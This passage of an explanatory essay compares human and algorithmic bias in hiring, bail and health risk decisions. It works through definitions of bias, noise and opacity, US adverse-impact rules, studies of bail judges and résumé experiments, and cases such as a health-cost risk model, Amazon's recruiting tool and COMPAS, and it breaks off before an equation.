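# Human bias and algorithmic bias in hiring and risk decisions: does opacity make unfairness harder to see?

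## What bias, noise and opacity mean when people or models decide

Employers, lenders and courts make screening decisions when they choose whom to hire, lend to or release before trial without knowing what each person will later do. For a long time people made these decisions unaided. Now trained models often advise or replace them. A trained model is a program whose decision rule was fitted to past data by a computer, not written by a programmer. People and models both make systematic errors, and both can treat members of one group worse than members of another. Researchers and lawyers disagree about whether such treatment is harder to find in people's decisions or in models' decisions.

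For example, a woman applies for a sales job. A recruiter reads her application for a minute and turns it down because she "didn't seem the right fit". A trained model gives the same application a score of 41, and the employer invites only people who score above 50. The woman suspects that her sex counted against her.

An investigator can ask the recruiter for reasons, but the recruiter may lie. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2019) add in *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* that the recruiter may not know the real reasons, since people often construct their explanations after the fact. The investigator can also tally the recruiter's past decisions. If the company that owns the model allows it, the investigator can test the model by changing the applicant's sex in the file, running the model again and comparing the scores. Reading the code will probably not be enough to show whether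 the model is biased because, as Kleinberg and colleagues put it, to know what an algorithm will do, one must run it.

### Three things called bias

People on different sides of this debate use the word "bias" for different things, and some of their disagreement comes down to that.

Psychologists use "bias" to mean cognitive bias, an error in human judgement that repeatedly goes in the same direction. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky made this sense famous in the 1970s, when they traced such errors to heuristics, mental shortcuts that replace a hard judgement with an easier one. This definition does not refer to groups. Statisticians often mean a disparity, a measured difference between groups in outcomes or error rates, whatever its cause. Lawyers mean discrimination, which is treating people worse without justification, either because of their group membership or through a rule that burdens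 their group.

Any of the three can occur without the others. For example, a recruiter who overrates anyone interviewed just after a weak candidate has a cognitive bias. But if the interview order is random, men and women are equally likely to benefit, so the bias doesn't favor either group.

Kleinberg and colleagues give an example from college admissions of a disparity that doesn't come from biased judgment. If one group's schools have fewer resources, its members' applications may be weaker on average. An admissions officer who judges every file accurately against a sound standard will then admit them at a lower rate. These applicants may well have been treated unfairly before their files reached the officer.

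An employer can discriminate without making a factual error or hiring men and women at different rates. Suppose an employer has accurate figures showing that women leave the job sooner than men, and deducts points from every woman's score for that reason. US law forbids the deduction, because an accurate statistic about a group does not justify marking down its members. Now suppose that the women who apply are stronger than the men in other respects. Of 100 men, 30 score high enough to be hired. Of 100 women, 40 would have scored high enough without the deduction, but only 30 do with it. Men and women are hired at the same rate, even though ten women have lost a job because of their sex.

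Trained models can produce the same pattern. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (Ferrara, 2026) describes a model that favours a group on one feature and penalises it on another, so the two effects cancel in the final figures.

### Bias and noise in a set of scores

Not all error is systematic. Noise is unwanted variation between judgements that should be the same, as when two recruiters give one file very different marks, or one recruiter marks it differently on Monday and on Friday. Statisticians can split the total error of a set of scores into the two parts:

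mean squared error = bias² + noise²

An error here is the score minus the true value. Bias is the average error, and noise is the standard deviation of the errors, which measures how widely they spread around that average. The average squared error equals bias squared plus noise squared. Each error is b + d, where b is the bias and d is that error's deviation from it, so its square is b² + 2bd + d². The deviations average to zero, so averaging the squares removes the middle term and leaves b², the bias squared, plus the average of d², the noise squared.

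Suppose two recruiters score the same four candidates, and the employer later learns how well each would have done in the job.

| Candidate | True performance | Recruiter A's score (error) | Recruiter B's score (error) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 42 (−8) | 58 (+8) |
| 2 | 60 | 56 (−4) | 56 (−4) |
| 3 | 70 | 62 (−8) | 78 (+8) |
| 4 | 80 | 76 (−4) | 76 (−4) |

Recruiter A's errors average −6 and lie 2 points either side of that, so A's mean squared error is 36 + 4 = 40. Recruiter B's errors average +2 and lie 6 points either side, so B's is 4 + 36 = 40. The two are equally inaccurate by this measure but need different corrections. Adding 6 points to all of A's scores reduces the mean squared error to 4, while subtracting 2 points from all of B's reduces it only to 36. If the employer invites everyone who scores above 50, whether candidate 1 is invited depends on which recruiter scores the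 file.

The formula can also mislead an auditor looking for unfairness. Suppose candidates 1 and 3 are men, and 2 and 4 are women. Recruiter B then overrates each man by 8 points and underrates each woman by 4, which gives men a consistent advantage of 12 points. A calculation over all four candidates treats all of that advantage as noise, because only their average error counts as bias. To find the advantage, the auditor has to calculate the errors separately for men and women. The auditor also needs the true values, but employers seldom learn how the people they rejected would have performed.

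A fixed formula always gives the same file the same score, so it removes day-to-day variation. A language model that picks its words partly at random may give it different scores. Even a consistent formula can be biased. *Secondary Bounded Rationality* (Xiao, 2025) cites the book *Noise*, by Kahneman and his co-authors, for the point that algorithms can reduce human biases and still have biases of their own, from flaws in their design or data.

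### How training produces a screening rule

Training starts with data, say the files of 5,000 people a company has hired. Each file holds features, such as years of sales experience and a test score. It also holds a label, which is the recorded outcome the model should predict, such as first-year sales. The builders also choose an objective, which is a quantity for the computer to minimize or maximize. A common choice is the average squared difference between prediction and label.

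A very simple model might have this form:

predicted sales = a + b × years of experience + c × test mark

The training procedure searches for the values of a, b and c that minimize the average squared gap across the 5,000 files. The company can then apply the formula to people who were not in the data. Larger models work on the same principle, with thousands, millions or billions of adjustable numbers instead of three.

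Kleinberg and colleagues point out that "the algorithm" is two algorithms. The trainer takes in past data and produces a rule. The screener is that rule, which takes in one applicant's features and returns a score. People often confuse the two, which makes it hard to say where a fault lies. The trainer may be standard software that works flawlessly, while the screener gives women lower scores because the label it was trained to predict was "was hired" and the company's managers used to pass women over. Searching the training code for prejudice would then find nothing, because the fault would lie in the choice of label. Xiao lists data collection, feature preparation, target design and learning strategy as the four points where bias can enter a hiring model, and people make choices at all of them.

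Removing sex or race from the features still leaves traces of it, because other features can act as proxies, or stand-ins. For example, the name of a college can be a proxy for race.

Kleinberg and colleagues analyze only models that learn from past cases to predict a stated outcome, and they say that other kinds need a separate analysis. A general-purpose language model that an employer asks to rate CVs is one of those other kinds. Its developer trained it mostly on text, not on this employer's hires, so there may be no label such as first-year sales to inspect. The employer's written instructions partly take the place of the objective used to train the simpler models.

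### Measuring a gap, and what US law does with it

The simplest measure of a disparity in hiring is the selection-rate ratio, one group's selection rate divided by another's. A ratio of 1 means both groups are selected at the same rate. If a company invites 24 of 100 Black applicants and 40 of 100 white applicants, the ratio is 0.24 / 0.40 = 0.60.

Under a rule of thumb in employee selection guidelines from 1978, US enforcement agencies generally take a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact (Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, or EEOC, 2024). Four-fifths of 40% is 32%, so the company in the example falls short by eight invitations.

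The threshold is rough, and the guidelines allow exceptions in both directions. With only five applicants from a group, one decision can move its rate from 20% to 40%, and the ratio in the example from 0.5 to 1. A company that invites 3,600 of 10,000 women and 4,000 of 10,000 men has a ratio of 0.90 and meets the threshold, although the gap of 400 people is far too large to be due to chance. Ferrara criticises fixed thresholds for these reasons and argues for statistical tests that account for group size.

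A low ratio does not by itself show discrimination, and the law distinguishes two kinds. Disparate treatment means treating people worse because of race, sex or another protected trait, whether the reason is dislike, customers' tastes or an accurate statistic. Disparate impact means that a seemingly neutral requirement, such as a minimum running speed for police recruits, disadvantages one group more than others without adequate justification. For an employer, adequate justification means a strong connection to the job.

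The guidelines turn the second idea into a procedure. If a selection method has an adverse impact, the employer has to validate it by showing evidence that it predicts or reflects job performance. Otherwise the agencies will generally consider it discriminatory. The agencies usually begin with the hiring process as a whole, and if the overall rates pass, they do not normally examine the separate steps. They could therefore miss a screening model that disadvantages women and an interview round that favours them if the two effects offset each other.

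The rules are changing. In May 2023 the EEOC's *Title VII and AI* (2023) discussed how to assess adverse impact in selection tools that use AI under Title VII, the part of the Civil Rights Act that covers employment. In June 2026 the Justice Department concluded that the EEOC's disparate-impact guidelines violate the Constitution by pressuring employers to discriminate by race. A month later the EEOC published plans to rescind the guidelines that contain the four-fifths rule, with a final rule projected for November 2026, to take effect in January 2027. According to National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026), disparate-impact liability would remain because it is in the statute, and private plaintiffs and state agencies could still sue. A separate proposal may matter more for detecting bias, because it would end the federal duty to keep selection records that permit analysis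 by race, sex and ethnicity. Without those records, nobody can calculate the ratio used in the four-fifths rule.

### Kinds of opacity and ways around them

A model is opaque when people cannot follow how it gets from input to decision. Burrell (2016) distinguishes three reasons for this in *How the machine thinks*, with examples that include credit scoring and loan qualification. A company or state may keep the model's workings secret on purpose. The people who examine them may lack the technical training to understand them. Or the opacity may come from how machine learning works and the scale at which it operates, so that even the engineers who built the model cannot trace how thousands of interacting numbers produced one score.

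Each reason for opacity needs a different remedy. A court can order disclosure, and a regulator that lacks expertise can hire experts. Neither step does much about complexity, because even an expert with full access cannot follow all of the model's arithmetic. Most of the dispute over opaque models is about complexity, though in practice the models are often secret as well.

One way to avoid complexity is to use an interpretable model, which is simple enough for a person to follow its actual calculation. For example, a scorecard might give two points for each year of experience and five for a second language, with an invitation at twelve points. A rejected applicant can add up the points and see what was missing.

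Another option is to keep the complex model and use a separate method to explain its decisions afterwards. Shapley values, for instance, split an applicant's score into a contribution from each feature. Because the explanation is separate from the model, it can be wrong about how the model reached its decision. This problem doesn't arise with a scorecard, because its scoring rules are themselves the explanation. The reasoning a language model writes before its answer can also be wrong about how the model reached that answer.

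An outcome test requires only the decisions, not an explanation of how they were made, so an auditor can apply it to people as well as to models. The auditor either compares decisions across groups, as with the selection-rate ratio, or runs a paired test by submitting two applications that differ in one attribute and comparing the results.

There are three main positions on what opacity means for unfairness. The first is that opaque models hide discrimination, so anyone who uses a model to decide about people must be able to explain it. Kleinberg and colleagues defend the second, that investigators can examine a model more thoroughly than a person, as long as the law makes the model's builders keep the data and let investigators experiment with it. The third is that people are just as opaque as models, so it makes little sense to hold models to a standard of explanation that no recruiter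 could meet.

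## How human judgement errs in hiring and in judging risk

Recruiters and bail judges have to predict how strangers will behave, usually with little evidence and little time. In most US jurisdictions, a bail hearing lasts only a few minutes and the judge sees the defendant over a video link (Arnold, Dobbie and Yang, *Racial Bias in Bail Decisions*, 2018). Under those conditions, people rely on heuristics, or mental shortcuts. Tversky and Kahneman described three in *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974). They thought all three were generally useful, but were interested in the errors that come with them.

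### Three shortcuts and their errors

People who rely on **representativeness** judge how likely someone is to belong to a class by how closely that person resembles a typical member. Tversky and Kahneman gave participants short personality sketches, supposedly drawn at random from a group of 100 engineers and lawyers. Some participants heard that the group contained 70 engineers and 30 lawyers, and others heard the reverse. By the rules of probability, the odds that any given sketch described an engineer should have been 5.44 times higher for those who heard "70 engineers" (7/3 divided by 3/7). The two sets of participants gave almost the same answers. One sketch described Dick, a well-liked married man of 30, and contained nothing relevant to his profession. Participants still put the chance that he was an engineer at 50%, whichever mix they had heard about. When they had no sketch, they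 correctly answered 70% or 30%.

A bail judge can make this mistake with a defendant who seems evasive. Suppose police rearrest 20 of every 100 people a court releases, and 60% of those 20 seemed evasive at the hearing, compared with 30% of the other 80. Of the 36 who seemed evasive, 12 were rearrested and 24, or two thirds, were not. A judge who goes by resemblance would still see an evasive defendant as a likely reoffender.

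Interviewers use the same shortcut when they are asked how a candidate will perform in two years and answer with how well the interview went. Tversky and Kahneman report a similar error in a study where people read a description of one practice lesson by a student teacher. Some rated the lesson, and others predicted how good the teacher would be five years later. The predictions were as extreme as the ratings, although one lesson is weak evidence of how a career will go. Knowing about the problem doesn't seem to help much. Tversky and Kahneman observed that psychologists who ran selection interviews were often confident in their predictions even though they knew of the large literature showing that such interviews are unreliable.

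**Availability** is the tendency to judge how often something happens by how easily examples come to mind. In one experiment, people heard a list of well-known men and women and then judged whether it had more men or women. They picked whichever sex had the more famous names, and they were wrong. A recruiter may similarly judge a college's graduates by one recent hire who quit after a month. Bail judges also have a skewed set of examples to remember. When a released defendant commits a new crime, the case returns to court for a hearing on whether to revoke bail. There is no such hearing for released defendants who behave, and detained defendants never get the chance to show what they would have done.

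People also remember pairings they expected to find. Tversky and Kahneman describe work by the psychologists Loren and Jean Chapman, who gave participants fictional patient records, each with a diagnosis and a drawing by the patient. Participants overestimated how often patients diagnosed as suspicious had drawn peculiar eyes, even when the records showed the opposite relationship. A manager who expects young mothers to miss work could read years of attendance records that show otherwise and still believe it.

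**Anchoring** is estimating a quantity by starting from a number already at hand and adjusting it too little. Tversky and Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune in front of people and asked whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was above or below the number it landed on, and then what the percentage was. The median estimate was 25% when the wheel stopped at 10 and 45% when it stopped at 65. Paying people for accuracy did not reduce the effect. In a bail hearing, the anchor might be the amount the prosecutor asks for. In hiring, it might be the candidate's last salary. If women's last salaries were lower for the same work, a manager who anchors on them will carry the gap into new offers without thinking about sex.

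### How a shortcut becomes a stereotype

Anchoring on salary harms women only because the anchor already differs between the sexes. Representativeness can produce group bias more directly. Bordalo, Coffman and colleagues (2016) model it mathematically in *Stereotypes*. They start from the idea that when people think about a group, they first think of whatever distinguishes it from other groups, even if it is rare within the group. For example, Americans think of Floridians as elderly, although only about 17% of Floridians are over 65. Florida's largest age bracket is 19 to 44, as in the country as a whole, but its share of over-65s is where it differs most from the rest of the country.

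The model measures how representative a trait is of a group with a ratio:

representativeness = P(trait | group) / P(trait | comparison group)

Here P(trait | group) is the share of the group that has the trait. In one version of the model, a person estimates each share as the true share multiplied by its representativeness raised to the power θ (theta), with the results rescaled to add up to 100%. Theta sets the strength of the distortion, and at θ = 0 beliefs are accurate.

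Suppose 10% of defendants in group A reoffend and 5% in group B do. With θ = 1, a judge who compares A with B arrives at these beliefs about A:

| Type of defendant | True share of A | True share of B | Ratio A/B | True share of A × ratio | Believed share of A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reoffends | 10% | 5% | 2.00 | 0.200 | 19% |
| Does not reoffend | 90% | 95% | 0.95 | 0.853 | 81% |

The judge believes that 19% of group A reoffend, nearly twice the true figure, and that 2.4% of group B do, about half the true figure. The judge therefore sees a gap of almost 17 percentage points when the real gap is 5. A judge who knows only the defendants' group, and detains anyone whose risk seems to be above 15%, will detain everyone in A and release everyone in B, but would release everyone in both groups if those beliefs were accurate.

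The believed rate also depends on the comparison group. When group A is compared with a group C in which 20% reoffend, the model gives a believed rate for A of 4.7%, because A now stands out for *not* reoffending. Bordalo and colleagues tested this kind of shift in a laboratory, using groups of everyday objects. When they changed only the group shown next to the target group, participants' estimates of the target moved towards whatever now distinguished it.

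It is hard to argue someone out of a stereotype of this kind because it gets the direction of a difference right, even though it gets the size wrong. The judge in the example can point to real statistics showing that group A reoffends more. This error in size also separates the model from what economists call statistical discrimination, in which people use *accurate* group averages to judge individuals. Not all stereotypes fit the model. Bordalo and colleagues note that many studies have found beliefs about race and gender to be roughly accurate, while others have found that people exaggerate or underestimate real differences. The evidence for exaggeration is stronger for beliefs about age and politics.

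### Testing bail judges

Arnold, Dobbie and Yang looked for this error in real bail decisions, using about 163,000 cases from Philadelphia (2010–2014) and 93,000 from Miami (2006–2014). Black defendants were 2.4 percentage points more likely than white defendants to stay in jail before trial. That gap alone doesn't show bias, since released Black defendants were also 1.9 points more likely to be rearrested.

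Comparing rearrest rates among the people judges released can mislead as a test for racial bias. Imagine a fair judge who releases everyone with a rearrest risk below 20%. If most white defendants have a risk of 5% and most Black defendants a risk of 15%, the released Black defendants will be rearrested more often on average, and the judge will look lenient towards them despite using the same cutoff for everybody. A better test compares the risk of *marginal* defendants, those the judge only just decided to release. If marginal white defendants turn out riskier than marginal Black ones, the judge has been accepting more risk from white people. The economist Gary Becker proposed this form of outcome test, but marginal cases have always been difficult to identify.

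Arnold and colleagues found them by comparing strict and lenient judges. Courts in both cities assigned these cases to judges more or less at random, so strict and lenient judges saw similar defendants. Suppose that out of every 100 defendants, a strict judge releases 60 and a lenient judge releases 70, and two more of the lenient judge's defendants are rearrested. Those two must come from the ten extra people released, so the rearrest rate at the margin is 20%.

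By this method, the rearrest rate was about 23.6% for marginal white defendants and 1.4% for marginal Black defendants, a gap of 22.2 percentage points. A second method, which gave each judge equal weight, put the gap at 23.1 points. Judges were releasing risky white defendants while detaining Black defendants who posed hardly any more risk than those they narrowly decided to release. A simple comparison of averages in the same data pointed, if anything, to bias against white defendants. However, both estimates of the gap are imprecise and only just statistically significant at the usual 5% level (p = .027 and .048).

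The cause of the gap is less certain. Arnold and colleagues favour the stereotype model over racial hostility as an explanation. Black defendants were slightly overrepresented among high-risk cases, at 1.2 times the white share of the riskiest 5%, and under the model this should lead judges to exaggerate Black defendants' risk. The researchers calculated that setting the model's stereotyping parameter, θ, to 1.9 would account for the release rate of Black defendants. At that value, judges would be treating Black defendants' average risk as 28.8%, when it was 23.5%. But they chose θ to match the release rate, so the match shows that stereotyping could have produced the gap but doesn't test whether it did.

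Their other evidence is suggestive too. Black and white judges showed similar bias, which is hard to explain by white hostility, though the estimates for each group were rough. Among Miami judges averaging 2.5 years of bail experience, the gap at the margin was about 49 points. The researchers found no statistically significant bias among Miami judges averaging 9.5 years, or among Philadelphia's full-time bail judges. That would make sense if judges unlearn a mistaken belief with practice, but the differences between experienced and inexperienced judges, and between the cities, were not statistically significant at the 5% level.

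Canay, Mogstad and Mountjoy argue in *On the Use of Outcome Tests for Detecting Bias in Decision Making* that what an outcome test can detect depends on how closely a decision-maker's choices follow the outcome being measured. Suppose a judge accepts more risk from defendants who have jobs, whatever their race. If marginal white defendants have jobs more often than marginal Black defendants, they will be rearrested more often, even though the judge applies the same rule to both groups.

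In *Comment on Canay, Mogstad, and Mountjoy (2020)*, Arnold, Dobbie and Yang replied that holding such characteristics fixed can hide discrimination. They imagined a judge who, out of hostility to Black people, is harsher on everyone from a postcode where 99% of defendants are Black, even though the postcode does not predict risk. This judge would look fair if defendants were compared only with others from the same postcode. They conceded that their original formal definition of bias had been imprecise, and their *Correction Appendix* (2020) replaced it with one that compares defendants only at the margin. Both sides could probably accept Hull's (2021) reading that a gap at the margin shows the judge is not simply ranking people by an accurate prediction of the legally relevant outcome. On that reading, the bail study found a real fault in the judges' decisions but did not establish whether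 the cause was race itself or something associated with race.

*Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2022), a later study, used a broader measure. It tested whether New York City judges released white and Black defendants at the same rate when the two groups would have behaved the same way if released. Nobody can observe how detained people would have behaved, but if a judge released nearly everyone, the average risk of each group would be visible. The researchers estimated that average by extrapolating from the most lenient judges. White defendants' release rate was 6.8 percentage points higher than Black defendants', and at least 4.2 of those points (62%) remained between defendants with the same potential for misconduct. The study found signs of both biased judgement and accurate statistical discrimination, the second of which Becker's test would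 miss. The disparity was larger among judges who were *not* newly appointed. This does not fit well with the idea that experience cures the problem, although this study and the earlier one measured different things.

### Résumé experiments on employers

Employers rarely learn how rejected applicants would have performed, so researchers can't easily run Becker's test on hiring. They can send out invented applications instead, as Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan did in *Are Emily and Greg More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004). They answered about 1,300 job advertisements in Boston and Chicago newspapers with nearly 5,000 résumés, and randomly gave each résumé a distinctively white or Black name. Employers called back 9.65% of the applicants with white names and 6.45% of those with Black names, so an applicant would have to answer about 10 advertisements to get one call with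 a white name and about 15 with a Black name. Better résumés raised callbacks noticeably for applicants with white names but much less for those with Black names.

Because the names were assigned to résumés at random, differences in qualifications can't explain the gap. However, a name may suggest social class as well as race, and few employers in the study received enough résumés to show much about any particular company.

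For *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers* (2022), Kline, Rose and Walters sent more than 83,000 applications to jobs across the country at 108 of the largest US employers. A distinctively Black name lowered the chance of being contacted by the employer by an average of 2.1 percentage points. The gap varied widely between companies, with a standard deviation of 1.9 points, nearly as large as the average itself. It would be 4.0 points at a company one standard deviation above the average and 0.2 points at a company one standard deviation below.

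With so many companies, some will appear to discriminate by chance. Kline and colleagues set their threshold so that no more than about 5% of the companies they singled out should be false alarms. Of the 108 companies, 23 met it, and roughly one of those is probably a false alarm. The researchers could not clear the other 85, since a small gap is hard to tell from chance even with hundreds of applications.

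The results for sex show how an average can hide discrimination. Men and women heard back at about the same rate overall, but J-PAL's *Characterizing Firm-Level Discrimination in the United States* explains that some firms favoured women and others favoured men. As a result, the gap between men and women varied more from company to company than the racial gap did, with a standard deviation of 2.7 points.

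These experiments cover only the first step of hiring, and they measure only the effect of the attribute the researchers changed. Arnold, Dobbie and Hull point out that such experiments miss harm that comes through other characteristics. For example, if an employer requires a qualification that the job doesn't need and that fewer Black applicants hold, two résumés identical except for the name will both meet the requirement or both fail it. The method also can't be used to study bail hearings, because a researcher can't send an invented defendant before a judge.

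### Noise, and judges before lunch

The errors described so far push judgements in a consistent direction, but professionals judging the same case also disagree with each other. Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein argue in *Noise* (2021) that organisations overlook how large this disagreement is. They recommend measuring it with a noise audit, in which several people judge the same cases independently. Executives at one insurance company guessed that two underwriters pricing the same risk would differ by about 10%, but the typical difference was 55% of the average of the two quotes. At that rate, one underwriter might quote a customer $10,000 and another about $17,600, and neither the customer nor the company would know that the quotes differed.

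The book also revisits a study from around 1980 in which 208 US federal judges set sentences for 16 invented cases. All the judges agreed on prison in only three cases. The average sentence was seven years, and two judges picked at random differed by nearly four years on average. About half of the variance between judges arose because some were harsher overall. The rest arose because judges ranked the cases differently; for example, one might be harder on fraud and another on robbery. This second kind of variation can include a judge's harshness towards one group of defendants.

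Written summaries leave out much of what a judge sees in court, so real cases are a useful check. In Philadelphia and Miami, where chance largely decided which judge heard a case, Arnold and colleagues found that judges' release rates had a standard deviation of 4 percentage points. The strictest and most lenient judges were 53.6 points apart, but that gap is inflated because a typical Miami judge heard only 179 of these cases in a year, so some extreme rates were due to luck. A defendant whose judge measured 10 points more lenient was only 3.9 points more likely to be released.

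The best-known evidence that judges are inconsistent is much weaker than its fame suggests. In *Extraneous factors in judicial decisions*, Shai Danziger, Jonathan Levav and Liora Avnaim-Pesso (2011) examined 1,112 rulings by eight Israeli parole judges. The judges ruled for the prisoner about 65% of the time at the start of each session. The rate fell almost to zero by the end and returned to about 65% after a food break. Many people took this to mean that judges rule against prisoners when hungry or tired.

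That reading requires the order of cases to be unrelated to their merits. Keren Weinshall-Margel and John Shapard (2011) asked people involved in the hearings and learned that the two were related. The boards tried to finish all the cases from one prison before a break, and within each prison's group the prisoners without lawyers, who won much less often, usually came last. Danziger and colleagues replied that the pattern remained after they accounted for legal representation. Andreas Glöckner (2016) raised a different problem in *The irrational hungry judge effect revisited*. Rulings in a prisoner's favour took longer, so a judge who avoids starting a long case just before lunch will push cases likely to succeed to after the break. Glöckner's simulations showed that such planning could produce much of the drop without anyone being hungry. Food may still have had some effect, but we can't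 tell from the study how much because nobody assigned the cases to time slots at random, which makes it weaker evidence than the bail studies.

The heuristics themselves have fared better, though unevenly. Richard Klein and colleagues (2014) repeated 13 psychology findings with more than 6,000 people in 36 samples. Anchoring replicated strongly in all four versions they tried. Two priming effects, in which a faint cue such as a picture of a flag is supposed to change people's attitudes, did not replicate. Bordalo and colleagues acknowledge such doubts about the priming studies they cite to support their own model. Neglect of base rates, the error with the engineers and lawyers, depends on the set-up. When Gerd Gigerenzer, Wolfgang Hell and Hartmut Blank (1988) let people draw the descriptions from an urn themselves, so they could see that the sampling was random, people gave the proportions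 much more weight. Recruiters and judges never see cases drawn this way, so the finding may offer little reassurance in practice.

### Why any one decision was made

All of this evidence comes from comparing many decisions. In the experiment by Kline and colleagues, out of every 1,000 applications with distinctively Black names, about 21 fewer got a reply than if the names had been white. Hundreds of others would have got no reply under any name, and nothing in the data distinguishes the 21 from them. Arnold, Dobbie and Yang could likewise estimate the standards judges applied when releasing Black and white defendants across a quarter of a million cases, but they could not determine whether a white defendant with the same record as a particular Black man in a Miami jail would have been released.

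Judges may be unable to say whether bias affected their decisions. Tversky and Kahneman thought that people seldom discover their own biases because they don't keep the right records. To find out that only half of the things they called 90% certain came true, people would have to write down each prediction with its probability, group the predictions by probability and count the results. Hardly anyone does this. Asking judges for their reasons may not reveal a bias either, because people often know little about why they decided as they did.

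## How trained models come to disadvantage groups

Most of the faults that make a trained model disadvantage a group lie in its training data, and they leave little trace in the list of numbers that makes up the model's rule. An investigator can read those numbers if the owner allows it, whereas a judge's rule for releasing people exists only in the judge's head.

### A label that measures the wrong thing

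Many US health systems use commercial models to find patients with complex needs for programmes that give them extra help. By industry estimates, they apply such models to about 200 million people a year. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one of the most widely used models, which gave each patient a risk score. Patients at or above the 97th percentile qualified for the programme automatically, and those between the 55th and 96th percentiles might join if their doctors agreed.

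Black patients were much sicker than white patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, they had 26% more chronic illnesses on average. Black patients made up 17.7% of those who qualified automatically, and the researchers calculated that they would have made up 46.5% without the bias.

The fault was in the label, which was the cost of care. The designers wanted to find people in poor health, but no single entry in a medical record measures health, so they trained the model to predict cost instead. Sicker people usually cost more to treat, but Black patients tended to receive less treatment than equally ill white patients. A Black patient whose care had cost $5,000 was therefore sicker, on average, than a white patient whose care had cost the same. The model predicted cost about equally well for both races, so an auditor who compared its predictions with its label would have found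 nothing wrong.

The researchers took their findings to the manufacturer, which confirmed the bias in data on more than 3.5 million patients. According to Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias*, the researchers and the manufacturer then worked together on a new label that combined cost with the number of active chronic conditions. By one measure, the new label reduced the bias by more than 80%.

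Someone reading the finished rule might notice that it predicted medical costs rather than illness. They would still need separate data on the patients' health to learn that Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same costs. Obermeyer and colleagues add that outside researchers seldom have access to a model's training data or objective, so they can document a disparity but have to guess at its cause.

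### Past prejudice and its proxies

An accurate label can also reflect prejudice, as "was hired" does when a company's managers used to pass women over. Suppose 500 men and 500 equally good women applied, and the managers hired 200 men (40%) and 100 women (20%). A model that predicts "was hired" from the applicant's sex will give men a score of 40% and women a score of 20%, and anyone who reads this rule will see the problem.

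Now suppose the company deletes sex from the files. Of the 500 women, 150 mention a women's organisation on their résumés, and the managers hired 30 of them, the same 20% rate as for other women. No man mentions one. Among the other 850 applicants, the managers hired 270, or 32%. A model trained on these files will score anyone who mentions a women's organisation at 20% and everyone else at 32%. The average woman's score is then about 28%, so this one proxy restores 3.5 points of the original 20-point gap, and more proxies would restore more of it.

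If the company invites everyone who scores above 30%, the model will reject all 150 women who mention a women's organisation, whereas the prejudiced managers had hired 30 of them.

Amazon encountered the problem of proxies when it tried to automate its search for job candidates. In *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women*, Dastin (2018) reported on the project for Reuters, based on interviews with five people familiar with it. Starting in 2014, a team built 500 models for different jobs and locations, and trained them to recognise some 50,000 terms from résumés the company had received over ten years, mostly from men. The tool rated applicants from one to five stars. By 2015 the company had realised that the tool was not rating applicants for technical jobs in a gender-neutral way. The tool marked down graduates of two all-women's colleges and résumés that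 contained the word "women's", as in the name of a chess club.

Amazon edited the models to treat those terms neutrally, but the models might still have sorted applicants by other terms linked to sex. They also favoured verbs such as "executed" and "captured", which were more common on male engineers' résumés. Someone inspecting the models could easily spot a penalty for "women's", but would need to compare how often men and women used "executed" to see a problem with favouring it, and there were tens of thousands of terms to check. The company disbanded the team by early 2017.

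The case is better evidence of how proxies work than of how much harm they do. Dastin does not report what the models were trained to predict, so the tool may have copied prejudiced decisions or just reflected that most past applicants were men. Amazon said its recruiters never used the tool to evaluate candidates, though it did not dispute that they had looked at the recommendations. The models also recommended unqualified people for all kinds of jobs, which was another reason to abandon them.

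Deleting every proxy is rarely practical, because many proxies also carry information needed for the decision. Matt Kusner and Joshua Loftus give the example of parole in a 2020 essay included in Stoyanovich and Wood's course reader, *Introduction and Algorithmic Fairness (Part 2)*. A prisoner's number of previous offences seems plainly relevant to parole, but it can also reflect racial bias in past policing. Designers who delete all data with a history like this may have none left, but the model will use any they keep.

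### People and outcomes missing from the data

Training minimises average error, so it gives little weight to small groups. Suppose 5% of the files come from one group. A rule that is off by 10 points for each of them adds 5 to the average squared error (0.05 × 100). Being off by 2.3 points for everyone else would add about as much. Training will therefore favour a rule that makes large errors about the minority if it fits the majority slightly better.

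Developers train most language models largely on English text from Western sources, which might put other speakers at a disadvantage. In *Invisible Filters*, Rao, Venkatesan and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o and Gemini Flash 1.5 rate interview transcripts from 100 job seekers in India and 100 in the UK and Ireland. Although the researchers had removed names and places, the Indian transcripts scored lower on all four measures, including hireability. Differences in vocabulary and sentence length did not fully explain the gap. Changing the names in the Indian transcripts to suggest a different gender, caste or region had no statistically significant effect, so an employer who tested for bias only by swapping names would have missed the gap between the two groups.

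The training text may not have caused the gap. The Indian participants were all students aged 18 to 23 from the researchers' university, while the others were native English speakers, half of them 30 or older. The second group may have given better interviews. To settle this, someone would need to compare the models' scores with an independent measure of how good the answers were.

An investigator can find out who was missing from a model's training data by counting the training files by group, if the owner has kept the files and recorded the groups. The trained model alone does not show this.

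Rejected applicants and detained defendants leave no outcome for a model to learn from. As a result, the model can overrate or underrate people. If managers hired people without degrees only when they were very impressive in person, and the files don't record this, the model will overrate other applicants without degrees. If managers never hired anyone from a certain college, the model's predictions about that college's graduates have to be based on how other people performed.

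The errors that exclude people are the hardest to correct. Pagan, Ebling and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models* that an interviewer will probably catch a weak candidate whom a model has let through, but a strong candidate whom it has filtered out never gets an interview. If the company retrains the model on the people it selected, the new data will include the weak candidates who were let through but not the strong ones who were filtered out. Testing the model on past hires doesn't help either, since the company already knew their outcomes.

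### COMPAS and incompatible measures of fairness

A model can also make different kinds of mistakes about two groups, partly for arithmetic reasons. This became clear in a dispute over COMPAS, a tool made by Northpointe that scores defendants from 1 to 10 for their risk of reoffending. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica compared the scores of people in Broward County, Florida, with their records over the next two years. Among those who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have had a high-risk score. ProPublica concluded that the tool was biased against Black people. Northpointe replied that among people with high-risk scores, about the same share of each race reoffended.

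Both were right about the numbers. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed how the two findings fit together with an equation that holds for any group:

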